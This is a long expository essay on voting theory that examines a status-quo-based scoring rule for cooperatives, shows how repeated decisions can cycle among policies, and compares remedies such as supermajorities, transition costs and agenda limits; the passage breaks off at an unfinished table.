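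The group's constitution first lays down how to measure the distance between two policies. Each member then names an ideal point, which counts both as a vote and as a proposal. If v is the member's ideal point, s the status quo, p a proposal and d the distance, the member's gain from p is

d(v, s) − d(v, p).

The gain is positive if p is nearer to the ideal point than the status quo is.

The constitution also sets a support threshold of at least one half. A proposal qualifies if at least k members have a positive gain, where k is that share of the members, rounded up to a whole number. The proposal's score is the k-th largest gain. With an odd number of members and a threshold of one half, this is the median gain. The group adopts the qualifying proposal with the highest score, and keeps the status quo if nothing qualifies.

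Suppose that a cooperative charges a commission of 20 per cent and its five members want 10, 15, 18, 22 and 25 per cent. A move to 18 per cent brings the first three members 2 points closer to their preferred rates and takes the other two 2 points further away, so the median gain is 2 points. Moving to any of the other four members' preferred rates has a negative median gain. The cooperative therefore adopts 18 per cent, the choice of Black's median voter.

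With an even number of members, a threshold of one half lets a proposal through when exactly half of them gain, even if the other half lose. Shapiro and Talmon advise setting the threshold slightly higher if a group wants to require a strict majority.

An epoch is one complete decision, during which the status quo stays fixed. Members submit their ideal points in sealed votes and cannot change them once the votes are opened. These points form the first list of proposals. In each later round, any member may add a "public proposal" from any source. It must bring its proposer a gain, have enough support, lie at least a set distance from every vote and every earlier public proposal, and score higher than the winner of the previous round. Members don't vote on it, because their gains can be calculated from their ideal points. The epoch ends when the same proposal wins two rounds in a row or nothing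 qualifies for two rounds in a row.

Every epoch ends. A public proposal must be nearer to its proposer's ideal point than the status quo is, so it lies inside one of the circles centered on the ideal points and passing through the status quo. Only finitely many points fit inside those circles if they must all be at least some fixed distance apart.

### The triangle with P in force

In the triangle example, P is 5 units from A, 3 from B and 7 from C. The table gives each voter's gain from six proposals if P is the status quo.

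| Proposal | A | B | C | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 2 | −4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| R | −2 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| The triangle's centre | 0.38 | −1.62 | 2.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| A's ideal point | 5 | −5 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| B's ideal point | −3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C's ideal point | −3 | −5 | 7 | −3 | −0.33 |

None of the three ideal points qualifies, so P survives the first round. If A or C then proposes Q, Q qualifies with a score of 2. Nobody can add R, because only C gains from it, although R would beat Q in a direct vote.

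No other policy on the plane scores as high as Q. Two voters can both gain only if their distances from the proposal add up to less than their distances from P. Their distances from the proposal always add up to at least 8, the length of the triangle's side. The distances of A and C from P add up to 12, so A and C can gain at most 4 in total, or 2 each. B and C can gain at most 1 each, and A and B cannot both gain. Once somebody has proposed Q, no later proposal can improve on it, so the epoch ends with Q.

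### The theorem and its proof

Shapiro and Talmon's theorem holds for every distance measure, every support threshold and every way of turning a list of gains into a score. In each round, the group either adopts a qualifying proposal with the highest positive score or adopts none, and the proposals cannot form a cycle.

Each proposal gets a numerical score. Because the list is finite, some proposal has the highest score, and a tie-breaking rule settles any draw. If one proposal scores higher than a second, and the second higher than a third, then the first scores higher than the third, so the ranking cannot cycle. The group never holds a majority vote between two proposals, so the majority cycles that Plott and McKelvey studied cannot arise.

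This is correct, but the status quo plays no part in the argument. Any rule that gives each proposal on a fixed list a number, such as plurality voting, has the same property, because numbers cannot cycle. The Plott and McKelvey theorems concern majority preferences between pairs of policies, and scoring does not change those preferences. R still beats Q, Q still beats P and P still beats R. The rule avoids the cycle only because the group never chooses directly between Q and R.

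### What the status quo adds

Scores that ignore the status quo have worked in the same policy spaces for some time. Bulteau, Shahaf and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregation over Metric Spaces*, a paper with Shapiro and Talmon among its coauthors, looked for the policy that minimises some total of the members' distances. One of their examples has three people dividing a budget. The first wants to spend it all on beer, the second half on tea and half on cookies, and the third a third on each. Three ways of adding up the distances give three budgets:

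- The smallest sum of distances gives the third person's budget, with 33 per cent for beer.
- The smallest sum of squared distances gives the average of the three, with 44 per cent for beer.
- The smallest maximum distance gives the midpoint between the first two people, with 50 per cent for beer.

The third person's budget is also a Condorcet winner, because it lies on the line between the other two. Bulteau and colleagues note that a budget vote usually has no such winner, but that some budget always minimises each of these totals. So a group can reach a definite answer when majority preferences cycle, without giving the status quo any role.

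The status quo serves as the zero point for scoring proposals. On the triangle, minimising the sum of distances selects the centre whatever policy is in force. If the midpoint of AB is in force, moving to the centre makes both A and B worse off, overriding a majority that prefers the status quo. Shapiro and Talmon's rule excludes the centre in that case. With an odd number of members, any policy that replaces the status quo under the rule is closer to the ideal points of more than half of them.

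The status quo can also change how proposals rank against each other, but this depends on the score. If the group uses the mean gain, which Shapiro and Talmon offer as an alternative, the score of p is

(mean distance to s) − (mean distance to p).

The first term is the same for every proposal, so the qualifying proposal with the smallest total distance wins, and the status quo affects only which proposals qualify. Every change must also reduce the total distance, but the median rule doesn't require this. Under the median rule, the ranking of proposals also depends on the status quo. Q scores higher than the centre when P is in force, but when R is in force, the centre scores 0.38 and Q scores −2.

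A group can also be stable without a status quo if its members overlook small improvements. Suppose voters abandon a policy only for a rival less than about 41 per cent (√2 − 1) as far from them. According to *Plurality in Spatial Voting Games with constant β* (2020), in any policy space, every group then has a policy from which no rival can draw more than half of the voters. On the triangle, the centre is such a policy even if voters leave it for any rival less than 86 per cent as far away. This policy depends only on the ideal points, so the group's earlier decisions don't affect it.

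### What the rule gives up

In the table above, both Q and the centre qualify. The group adopts Q, even though B and C prefer the centre, which would win a direct vote by two to one. Shapiro and Talmon's 2019 rules would all have chosen the centre because they compare viable proposals with one another, a step the 2026 rule drops.

The rule can even fail to choose a Condorcet winner. In the earlier group of five voters at (0, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), the origin beats every other policy. Suppose the status quo is (0.5, 0).

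| Voter's ideal point | Gain from the origin | Gain from (0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| (2, 0) | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| (0, 3) | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| (0, −3) | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| Median gain | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The origin is one voter's ideal point, so it is on the first list and wins the first round. The voter at (0, 3) can then propose (0, 0.2), if the minimum distance required between proposals is at most 0.2. This proposal scores six times as high as the origin and replaces it, although the other four voters prefer the origin. Plott's condition holds here, so majority voting already had a stable outcome without the scoring rule.

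A proposal's score is the median member's gain, and the median member can differ from one proposal to another. In the table, the origin's score is the gain of the voters at (0, 3) and (0, −3), while the score of (0, 0.2) is the gain of the voter at (0, 3) alone. Shapiro and Talmon defend the median because economists who study cooperatives need a decision rule that maximises something, and because a member with an extreme ideal point has less influence on a median than on a mean. These are reasons to use the score, but they do not make the highest-scoring proposal the majority's choice.

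The rule also needs information that a majority vote does not, since voters choosing between two policies only have to say which is better. Here the group compares one member's gain with another's, so 2 units must mean the same to A as to C. Since members state only an ideal point, the group must also know how they judge every other policy. Bulteau and colleagues acknowledge that two people with the same ideal point may disagree about other policies, and that distances cannot express dependencies, such as a wish to fund one item only if another is funded too.

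Choosing a measure is even harder for texts. Shapiro and Talmon's default for bylaws counts the edits that turn one text into another. They concede that adding a single "not" is a small edit that reverses the meaning, while swapping in a synonym counts as an edit but leaves the meaning unchanged. They would like to replace the measure with one based on meaning.

### A budget for five freelancers

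Shapiro and Talmon illustrate the rule with a cooperative that divides its budget between marketing, infrastructure and member benefits. Each item gets a third at present. The five members want the following shares, in that order:

- Alice: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2
- Bob: 0.5, 0.2, 0.3
- Carol: 0.3, 0.5, 0.2
- Dan: 0.2, 0.4, 0.4
- Eve: 0.2, 0.6, 0.2

Each of these budgets benefits only two members, its proposer and one other, so none qualifies. In the example, a member then proposes (0.34, 0.40, 0.27), which wins three to two.

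This point is almost exactly the average of the votes, (0.34, 0.40, 0.26), although Shapiro and Talmon describe it as the geometric median, the budget with the smallest sum of distances to the five votes. Its shares also add up to 1.01. The true geometric median is about (0.316, 0.440, 0.243), and it does not qualify because only Carol and Eve gain from it. The next table gives the gains from both points, from Dan's ideal budget, which scores highest of the five, and from a fourth budget that is not in the paper.

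| Member | Average of the votes | Geometric median | Dan's ideal | (0.24, 0.44, 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.018 | −0.019 | −0.158 | −0.103 |
| Bob | −0.043 | −0.092 | −0.158 | −0.138 |
| Carol | 0.093 | 0.140 | −0.029 | 0.069 |
| Dan | −0.035 | −0.036 | 0.163 | 0.065 |
| Eve | 0.075 | 0.124 | 0.044 | 0.123 |
| Median gain | 0.018 | −0.019 | −0.029 | 0.065 |

The paper reports a median gain of 0.171 for the compromise and 0.140 for the best of the five ideal budgets. Recalculating from the published votes gives about 0.015 for the compromise as printed and −0.029 for the best ideal budget. Shapiro and Talmon's qualitative point still holds, since a compromise passes where every member's own proposal fails. But the margin is thin, because the compromise brings Alice, whose gain decides the result, less than 0.02 closer to her ideal budget.

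The fourth budget scores more than three times as high as the average of the votes. If Dan thinks of it, it replaces the compromise, and the supporters change from Alice, Carol and Eve to Carol, Dan and Eve. In a direct vote, Alice, Bob and Carol would keep the compromise. The outcome therefore depends on whether somebody finds this budget before the epoch ends.

The result also depends on how we assume voters measure distance. According to *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), some researchers argue that voters instead judge a budget by its smallest ratio of what an item gets to what they want it to get. Bob wants half of the budget to go to marketing, which gets 0.333 now and would get 0.34 under the compromise. By this measure he gains, and the compromise wins by four to one. The fourth budget cuts marketing to 0.24, and only Carol and Eve would still support it.

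### Whether members have a reason to vote honestly

The rule uses the ideal points that members report, so a member might get a better outcome by reporting a false one. Shapiro and Talmon's results on such misreporting are weaker than the term "strategy-proofness" in their headings suggests.

They state that, on a line, honesty is never worse than any misreport, whatever the others do. In the commission example, the member who wants 10 per cent can push the median up by naming a rate above 18, but cannot change it by naming a lower one. The claim is true if the number of members is odd or the threshold is above one half. It fails for an even number at a threshold of one half. Suppose that four members want 16, 18, 23 and 24 per cent and the current rate is 20. A move to 23 brings two members 3 points nearer, the highest score available, so 23 wins. If the member who wants 18 claims to want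 16, then 16 scores 4 and wins instead. The lie helps that member, who is 2 points from 16 but 5 points from 23. The published proof assumes that one member's position decides the outcome, but when half the votes are enough, there can be one such member on each side of the status quo.

Shapiro and Talmon show that, in two dimensions, a member can benefit from lying within a single round. In one of their examples, the status quo is (0, 0) and the ideal points are (2.5, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −1). If all three members are honest and nobody adds a proposal, (1, 2) wins and the first member gains 0.89. They argue that their protocol removes such opportunities because members seal their votes before they know what the others want.

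Sealed votes make lying riskier, but a member can still gain from it. Suppose the members in this example keep making proposals until nothing scores higher. If all are honest, they end up near (1.56, 1.63), and the first member gains 1.56. If the first member exaggerates and names (4, 0), they end up near (1.77, 1.49), and that member's true gain is 1.81. The member needs only a fair idea of what the other two want, which people in a small cooperative often have.

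The theorem about the whole protocol is compatible with this. Shapiro and Talmon prove that, for every false vote a member could cast, there is at least one situation in which honesty would have been strictly better. They construct it by dividing the other members almost evenly between the member's true ideal point and the false one, so that the member's own vote decides between the two. The proof applies to a threshold of one half, and they conjecture that the result extends to higher ones. The theorem rules out a lie that is sometimes better than honesty and never worse. Plurality voting has the same property, since a vote for a second choice backfires when the first and second choices are tied, yet tactical voting under plurality is common.

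A more informative supporting result is that a false vote cannot win support for a proposal the member really prefers to the status quo, because an honest vote would already have counted in its favour. False votes work by changing the scores of proposals or by taking support away from a rival.

A member can also make a proposal lose by adopting it as their ideal point. Shapiro and Talmon give an example with seven members, built from a list of distances rather than from points on a plane. At first, w wins with a median gain of 0.01, while its rival p has −0.01, and the same member is the median for both. When that member adopts w as their ideal point, their gains rise to 10 from w and 5 from p. A different member then becomes the median for both, with gains of 0.02 from w and 0.10 from p, so p wins. This cannot happen on a line if the threshold is one half and the number of members is odd.

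### Where good proposals come from

Members' own ideal points are often poor proposals for the group. Suppose three villages each lie one kilometre by road from the same crossroads and share a clinic in the first village. Moving the clinic to either of the other two would bring it nearer to only one village. Moving it to the crossroads would bring it a kilometre nearer to two villages, but the crossroads is no village's ideal site. Shapiro and Talmon define the compromise gap as the difference between the highest possible score and the best score among the ideal points, which is 1 in this case.

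On a line with an odd number of members and a threshold of one half, the gap is always zero, because the median member's ideal point has the highest score. In other spaces the gap is at most the distance from the best policy to the nearest ideal point. In the triangle, Q scores 2 and the best ideal point scores −1, so the gap is 3. This equals the limit, because Q is 3 units from A.

To see how easily members could close the gap, Shapiro and Talmon simulated groups with ideal points drawn evenly from an area of the plane. They took the midpoint of every pair of ideal points and kept the highest-scoring midpoint if it scored higher than the best ideal point.

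| Members | Cases with a gap | Cases where a midpoint helped | Average share of the gap closed when it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.6% | 66.8% | 41.1% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 87.8% | 61.1% |
| 21 | 100% | 96.3% | 79.4% |
| 51 | 96.0% | 98.0% | 96.3% |

The last column leaves out the cases where no midpoint helped. If we include them, midpoints close about 28 per cent of the gap on average in groups of five, the groups most likely to use such a procedure by hand. The figures for 51 members are slightly inconsistent, because a midpoint cannot improve on the best ideal point where there is no gap. The grid of points that approximated the whole plane probably missed some of the best policies, which would make the 96.3 per cent too high. All the ideal points are random, and Shapiro and Talmon leave tests on real cooperatives to later work.

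Restricting the choice to submitted proposals makes the computation easier when a group has to rank its priorities. Scoring the members' own rankings is quick, whereas finding the ranking with the smallest total distance from them is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. The gap is also smaller in this setting. With five priorities, it appeared in 63 per cent of simulated groups of five members and in 32 per cent of groups of 21.

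Members may also find compromises by talking to each other. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi et al., 2020) models this as a process in which coalitions form around proposals. A member joins a coalition only if its proposal is nearer to them than the status quo, and among such coalitions prefers larger ones. The process succeeds if it finds the proposal with the most supporters.

On a line, it is enough for one coalition to join another behind an existing proposal. On a plane, this can fail. Suppose the status quo is (0, 0), two members at (−3, 3) and (−3, 4) support (−3, 3), and two more at (3, 3) and (3, 4) support (3, 3). Neither pair accepts the other's proposal, but all four would support (0, 3). If we add a member at (−4, 0) to the first coalition and one at (4, 0) to the second, those two reject (0, 3), so the coalitions can compromise on it only without them. Elkind and colleagues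 prove that when any policy may be proposed and distances are measured in straight lines, compromises between two coalitions at a time always succeed in the end, for any number of issues.

That guarantee fails if every issue is a yes/no question, because there may be no policy in between. In one example with three such questions, the status quo is "no" to all of them. One member wants only the first change, one only the second, one only the third, one the first and second, and one the first and third. Three of the five members support making only the first change, but the members can get stuck in three coalitions, no two of which can find a proposal with more supporters than either already has, so all three would have to negotiate together.

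Success here means the largest number of supporters, not the highest median gain, and reaching it may take a long time. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022) proved in *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* that the number of compromises can grow exponentially and that finding even the next one can be computationally hard. When distances are measured in straight lines, it is easy to check whether there is a proposal that everybody prefers to the status quo. One exists exactly when all the ideal points lie strictly on one side of some line through the status quo (or, with more issues, a plane or its equivalent). There is no such proposal in the triangle when P is the status quo, because A and B lie in opposite directions from P.

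*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to write the compromises. Each simulated member had an ideal sentence about global warming, at most 15 words long and also written by the model. In each step, the program picked two coalitions, had the model write ten sentences combining their positions, and offered the one closest in meaning to both, with more weight for the larger coalition. On average, a majority formed after 4.8 steps with the best of three prompts, 7.5 steps when the model wrote one sentence per step, and 41.8 when it wrote random sentences.

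Most of the improvement thus came from asking for a combination at all, and a smaller part from choosing among ten. No people took part, and the members accepted or rejected each sentence according to a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, so the experiment tests the search, not whether people would accept the results. Some runs did not reach a majority within 10,000 steps. In all of these runs, members accepted only sentences closer to their ideal than the status quo, and a coalition let its members leave only if enough of them approved the new sentence.

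## Worked counterexample: repeated decisions when the status quo moves

Shapiro and Talmon's rules hold the status quo fixed during each decision, and no cycle can occur within that decision. The winning proposal then becomes the status quo for the next decision, so McKelvey's path can continue even with the status quo on every ballot. Rubinstein warned in 1980 that a system without an equilibrium might be "thrust into continuous cyclic change". The 2026 scoring rule allows such change even when nobody controls the agenda and the best possible proposal wins every time.

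### Three decisions on the triangle

With P in force, the scoring rule adopts Q, which has a median gain of 2. Suppose the group later decides again with Q in force, and then once more with the resulting policy in force. The members keep the same ideal points and vote honestly, the threshold is one half, and in every epoch somebody proposes the policy with the highest possible score. The table gives each voter's distance from the policy before and after each decision.

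| Epoch | Change | A | B | C | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P to Q | 5 to 3 | 3 to 7 | 7 to 5 | 2 |
| 2 | Q to R | 3 to 7 | 7 to 5 | 5 to 3 | 2 |
| 3 | R to P | 7 to 5 | 5 to 3 | 3 to 7 | 2 |

After three epochs P is back in force, and the fourth epoch repeats the first. No other proposal could have won, for the same reason that none could beat Q's score when P was in force. With Q in force, B and C are the pair that can gain 2 each, and only R gives them that. With R in force, the pair is A and B, and only P does so. This calculation is not in Shapiro and Talmon's papers, but it follows from their rule.

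Each voter gains 2 units in two of the three epochs and loses 4 in the other. A voter's distance from the policy averages 5 units over the whole cycle. The centre of the triangle is 4.62 units from every voter, so all three would be better off if the group settled there.

But it would not stay there. The next table starts from the centre and again assumes that the best possible proposal wins. Several proposals tie in the first two epochs, and the table follows one of them.

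| Epoch | New policy | From A | From B | From C | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the centre | 4.62 | 4.62 | 4.62 | |
| 1 | on AB | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.93 | 0.62 |
| 2 | on CA | 2.54 | 7.08 | 5.46 | 1.46 |
| 3 | on BC | 6.98 | 4.81 | 3.19 | 2.27 |
| 4 | on AB | 5.08 | 2.92 | 7.01 | 1.89 |
| 5 | on CA | 3.04 | 7.00 | 4.96 | 2.05 |
| 6 | on BC | 7.00 | 5.02 | 2.98 | 1.98 |

By the sixth epoch the group is almost exactly on the cycle of P, Q and R. Any other starting policy leads to the same cycle or to its mirror image. After one epoch the policy lies on a side of the triangle. If it is x units from the middle of that side, the next policy is

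(√(48 + x²) − x)/2 − 2

units from the middle of another side. This equals x only when x is 1, which is how far P, Q and R are from the middles of their sides, and each epoch at least halves the difference from 1.

Under this rule, the group stays within a much smaller region than McKelvey's theorem allows. The chair's earlier path from the centre to (18, 2.31) now fails at the second vote, because the members' ideal points are always on the list. Once the policy is (4, −2.21), the ideal points of A and B each have a median gain of 1.14, against 0.05 for the chair's next proposal. The group therefore cycles among moderate policies instead of ending up at a policy that everybody dislikes.

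The 2019 rules have the same weakness. If the list consists of P, Q and R, only one of the two alternatives to the status quo is viable at any time, and all the rules, from the conservative to the permissive, adopt it.

### Why the proof does not carry over

The proof that proposals cannot cycle relies on their scores being numbers, which cannot cycle. Within one epoch, the scores measure gains over the same status quo, but in the next epoch they measure gains over a different one. Q's score of 2 is a gain over P for A and C, and R's score of 2 is a gain over Q for B and C. Because different people gain, the two scores do not add up to a gain of 4 over P, and R's score when P is in force is −2.

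If the group scores proposals by their mean gain, every change it adopts reduces the members' total distance from the policy, so no policy can return. With P in force, the group would adopt the centre as soon as somebody proposed it, with the support of A and C. It would then stay there because no other policy has a smaller total distance.

This means keeping the centre even though A and B would both prefer the midpoint of AB. The mean also gives members more reason to exaggerate, as Shapiro and Talmon acknowledge, because every reported distance changes the score. The choice between the median and the mean therefore matters more over a series of decisions than in a single one.

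### What the two papers say about later decisions

The 2026 paper describes the status quo as "ever-present and evolving", but its guarantees apply to one epoch at a time. The proof that every epoch ends relies on a fixed status quo and a minimum distance between proposals. The distance rule resets each epoch, so it does not prevent P from returning in the third epoch.

Shapiro and Talmon do not discuss whether a series of epochs settles down. In the second epoch of their five-freelancer example, the members change the threshold for budget decisions but do not vote on the budget again. If they did, they could replace whatever budget they had adopted, because the five ideal budgets do not meet Plott's condition and so every possible budget loses to some other.

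The framework does help in one way, because its constitution divides the status quo into components, such as a commission rate, a budget and a board, which the group amends separately. Suppose the triangle's two issues are separate components and side AB is parallel to one issue's axis. The group then adopts the median position on each issue, which gives the midpoint of AB, and no change on a single issue can replace it. If the constitution had instead defined the issues so that BC was parallel to an axis, the group would have settled on the midpoint of BC. The people who define the components therefore influence the outcome. A budget with three items also remains a single component with two dimensions, and dividing it further is difficult because the shares must add up to the whole.

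The 2019 paper by Shapiro and Talmon comes closer to the problem. They define a "democratic action plan" as a sequence of policies that starts with the status quo, where each later policy wins or ties the vote held while the previous one is in force. They see such plans as a way for a community to reach a distant goal through steps that each have democratic support. They note that an endless plan "might not converge", and their example has a single voter whose ranking of three policies depends on which one is in force.

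The repeating sequence P, Q, R, P is also a democratic action plan, and here the voters' preferences never change. Shapiro and Talmon advise communities to plan only a few steps ahead and to reconsider at each step, since people cannot foresee what they will want in very different circumstances. This is sensible when the future is uncertain, but it does not help on the triangle, where voters judge each step correctly and still return to the start. Members who looked further ahead might refuse the first step, a possibility the next section considers.

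### Requiring more than a majority

A supermajority threshold is the oldest remedy. The economist Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that, under standard assumptions about preferences, some policy is always unbeatable if a change needs more than

d/(d + 1)

of the votes, where d is the number of issues. On a plane this is more than two thirds.

With Euclidean preferences, such a threshold also rules out cycles. On a plane, the argument has three steps:

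1. Any three coalitions that each contain more than two thirds of the voters have a member in common, because each leaves out fewer than a third.
2. Consider the area that each coalition's ideal points span. Any three of these areas share a point, so by a theorem of the mathematician Eduard Helly, all of them share one. Call it z.
3. Suppose that a proposal replaces the status quo. All its supporters' ideal points lie on its side of the bisector between the two policies. Since z lies among those ideal points, it is also on that side, and so it is nearer to the proposal than to the status quo.

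Every change therefore brings the policy closer to z, and the group can never return to a policy it has left. The same argument works for more issues, with larger coalitions. The table shows how many votes a change then needs.

| Number of voters | One issue | Two issues | Three issues | Five issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| 101 | 51 | 68 | 76 | 85 |

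A rule that accepts two thirds or more lets the cycle continue, because two of the three voters on the triangle are exactly two thirds. The 2026 scoring rule counts this way. Shapiro and Talmon use a two-thirds threshold for constitutional amendments in their example, and at that threshold a group of three still needs only two supporters. Only unanimity stops the cycle, but, as already noted, it also makes every policy in the triangle permanent. If P is in force when the group introduces the unanimity requirement, C remains 7 units from the policy for good.

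### The 64 per cent rule

Greenberg's threshold approaches 100 per cent as the number of issues grows. This is consistent with Caplin and Nalebuff's (1988) remark in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that, without restrictions on preferences, cycles are possible under any rule short of unanimity. They show that 64 per cent is enough to prevent cycles, however many issues there are, if voters' attitudes are sufficiently similar. Their two conditions restrict individual preferences and how preferences vary across the population. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) weakened these conditions and proved that under a 64 per cent rule nothing can beat the favourite policy of the mean voter, whose ideal point is the average of all the ideal points.

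The figure comes from geometry. If ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region, a straight cut through their average leaves at most

1 − (d/(d + 1))^d

of them on one side. This is one half on a line and five ninths on a plane. It rises slowly with the number of issues but never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 per cent. The earlier example of a million voters spread evenly over the triangle reaches the limit for a plane exactly.

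The result does not cover electorates split into separate camps. If a third of the voters are at each corner of the triangle, any two camps have 67 per cent of the votes and can overturn any policy. In a committee of three, the 64 per cent rule is the same as simple majority, because any two members exceed 64 per cent. The rule works best for large populations with one broad centre of opinion, where cycles are already small because the yolk is small. In Miller's simulated House of Representatives, an even smaller majority was enough, 230 votes out of 435.

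### The price of supermajorities, and how to change them

A higher threshold also blocks changes that have nothing to do with cycles. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) models a polarised parliament with independent members. The majority party has a share of 55 per cent and a proposal needs two thirds to pass, so no party can reach the threshold alone. Above a certain number of independents, a supermajority becomes extremely unlikely and the approval rate falls sharply, a condition the paper calls "structural paralysis".

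Voters may also be able to change the threshold. Suppose P is in force, and changing the policy takes three votes but changing the threshold takes only two. A and C can then lower the threshold and adopt Q. Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2021), in *How to Amend a Constitution?*, mention the "nuclear option" in the US Senate as a case of this kind. But they also warn that people may revolt against a constitution that is too hard to amend.

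Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon propose a solution in another 2021 paper, *In the Beginning there were n Agents*. Raising the threshold would require the new, higher share of votes, and lowering it would require the share currently in force. So a group would need a two-thirds vote either to adopt a two-thirds rule or to abolish it. They assume that each member has a preferred threshold and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Starting from simple majority, the group then reaches a threshold that it has no reason to change.

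This settles the choice of a threshold, which is a single number, but not the choice of policies under it. On the triangle, the group could adopt a unanimity rule only if all three voters agreed, and C would have good reason to refuse while P was in force.

Shapiro and Talmon apply this procedure to the five freelancers, whose preferred thresholds for budget decisions are 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3 and 3/4. Raising the threshold to two thirds fails because it needs four votes and only three members want a threshold that high. Raising it from one half to three fifths passes because it needs three votes and three members want at least three fifths. But a simple majority of five is also three, so the amendment has no effect. Under Abramowitz and colleagues' definition of thresholds, three fifths requires more than three votes out of five, so the amendment would fail.

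Schulze writes that supermajority requirements serve to protect the status quo and to prevent it from cycling when a group applies the method again to the same ballots with the winner as the new status quo. Any group can test a voting rule for such cycling before adopting it. Simple majority fails this test with P, Q and R, since the same three rankings produce a different winner each time.

### Making change costly

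Voters may also resist change because of transition costs. In the 2019 model, a voter's benefit from moving from s to p is the value of p, minus the value of s, minus a transition cost equal to the distance between s and p. Shapiro and Talmon use this cost to explain why rankings depend on the status quo, not as a remedy for cycles over time.

If voters measure value by how near a policy is to their ideal point v, the benefit is

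d(v, s) − d(v, p) − d(s, p).

This net gain can never be positive, because the direct distance from s to v is at most the distance by way of p. Nobody would therefore ever vote for a change. For example, the centre is 14 units from (18, 2.31), and moving there would bring the three voters closer by 13.5, 5.6 and 10.1 units. Subtracting the full 14 units leaves each voter with a loss, so all three would vote to keep (18, 2.31).

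The model does not require values and costs to be on the same scale, so the cost can be smaller. Suppose moving one unit costs each voter c units of distance. At the centre of the triangle, the directions to the three voters are 120 degrees apart. A short step halfway between the directions to two voters is 60 degrees from each, so it brings both closer by half its length. No step can bring two voters both closer by more than half its length, so if c is at least one half, no proposal can win two votes against the centre.

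A cost of this size also prevents cycles elsewhere. Each of the two supporters of a change comes closer by more than half the length of the move, and the third voter ends up further away by at most its full length. The voters' total distance from the policy therefore falls with every change. By the same argument, if a change needs k of n votes, a cost of

(n − k)/k

per unit rules out cycles among any n voters with Euclidean preferences. For a simple majority of 101 voters this is 0.98, nearly the full distance, but if 68 votes are necessary it is only 0.49. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and a smaller cost may be enough for a particular group.

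The price is again that bad policies survive. The next table shows which policies no proposal can replace on the triangle by majority vote.

| Cost per unit moved | Policies that stay in force permanently |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | The centre only |
| 0.71 | An area around the centre that reaches the middle of each side |
| 0.76 | A larger area that includes P, Q and R |
| 0.87 | The whole triangle |
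| 1 | Every policy on the plane |

A group usually cannot choose a cost of exactly one half, though that value looks ideal. The cost depends on the decision itself. Moving a hospital is expensive, while rewording a bylaw costs almost nothing. A group could add an artificial penalty to its scoring rule, but to set the right one it would have to know how its members' ideal points are arranged.

A flat cost for every change is less effective. Suppose each change costs every voter 1 unit. Nothing can then beat the centre, because no move from it brings two voters closer by more than 0.62 units. But if P is in force, the group still moves to Q, then to R and back to P, since each of these moves brings two voters closer by 2 units. The centre cannot replace P because it would bring A closer by only 0.38 units. The group therefore keeps cycling through P, Q and R and never adopts the centre, even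 though the centre would be stable.

### Limiting when a decision can be reopened

Many organisations fix a term during which a decision stands. If each decision on the triangle holds for five years, the cycle takes fifteen years. This reduces the cost and disruption of change but does not end the cycle. If the group instead limits the total number of votes, the limit decides the outcome. Starting from P, one vote leads to Q, two lead to R and three lead back to P. A would want to stop after one vote, C after two and B after three, so they would disagree about the limit as they do about the policy.

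The group could instead forbid any return to an earlier policy. With R in force and P forbidden, A and B would look for a policy close to P. Even if the ban covers everything less than 1 unit from P, they can find one that brings both of them 1.87 units closer, compared with 2 units for P. The ban also doesn't stop a chair from leading the group outwards, because the path to (18, 2.31) never visits the same policy twice.

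A stronger version of the ban, which extends Shapiro and Talmon's own idea, would keep every earlier status quo on the ballot and require a new proposal to beat all of them as well as the current one. After moving from P to Q, the group could not adopt R, which loses to P, but it could adopt the centre, which beats both P and Q. A replaced policy could never return, since it would have to beat itself. Every later policy would also have to beat the one the group started with, so by the 2r rule it could never be more than 2r further from the yolk's centre than that first policy, however many votes the group held. On the triangle 2r is 4.62 units, so a group that started at the centre could not reach (18, 2.31).

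Under this rule, the earliest policies can keep blocking changes after they have been replaced. With Q in force, B and C both want R but cannot have it, because A and B prefer an earlier policy to R. The list of old policies also grows with every change, and some of them may no longer be possible, such as keeping a hospital in a building that the city has since sold. If members join, leave or change their minds, the group must also decide whether to judge the old policies by the votes of the present members or by the votes recorded at the time.

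Shapiro and Talmon describe a milder procedure for drafting laws. The current law is the first common draft. Participants suggest, discuss and vote on changes, and the revised text becomes the draft and the status quo for the next round. The rounds continue until a time limit or, preferably, until there is a consensus or at least a majority that prefers the draft to the status quo. If the majority test compares the draft with the original law, the group can stop at the first draft that passes. On the triangle with P in force, both Q and the centre would pass, and the group would keep whichever came first.

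## Game theory: who may propose, and voters who look ahead

The cycle through P, Q and R requires that members can propose any policy at any time and that they vote for the nearer policy without thinking about the next decision. Real committees rarely work like that. From the late 1970s, political scientists argued that decisions are stable because rules limit who may propose what, even when members' preferences would allow a cycle.

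### One proposer, take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who asks voters to approve a budget. Only the official can propose one. If the voters reject it, the budget falls back to a level fixed by law, which is the model's status quo. The official knows the voters' preferences and wants to spend as much as possible.

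Suppose the median voter wants a budget of 50 and each voter prefers the budget nearer to their own ideal. If the status quo is 30, the median voter accepts any budget from 30 to 70, and so does everyone who wants more than 50. The official therefore asks for 70.

| Status quo | Budget the official gets |
|---|---|
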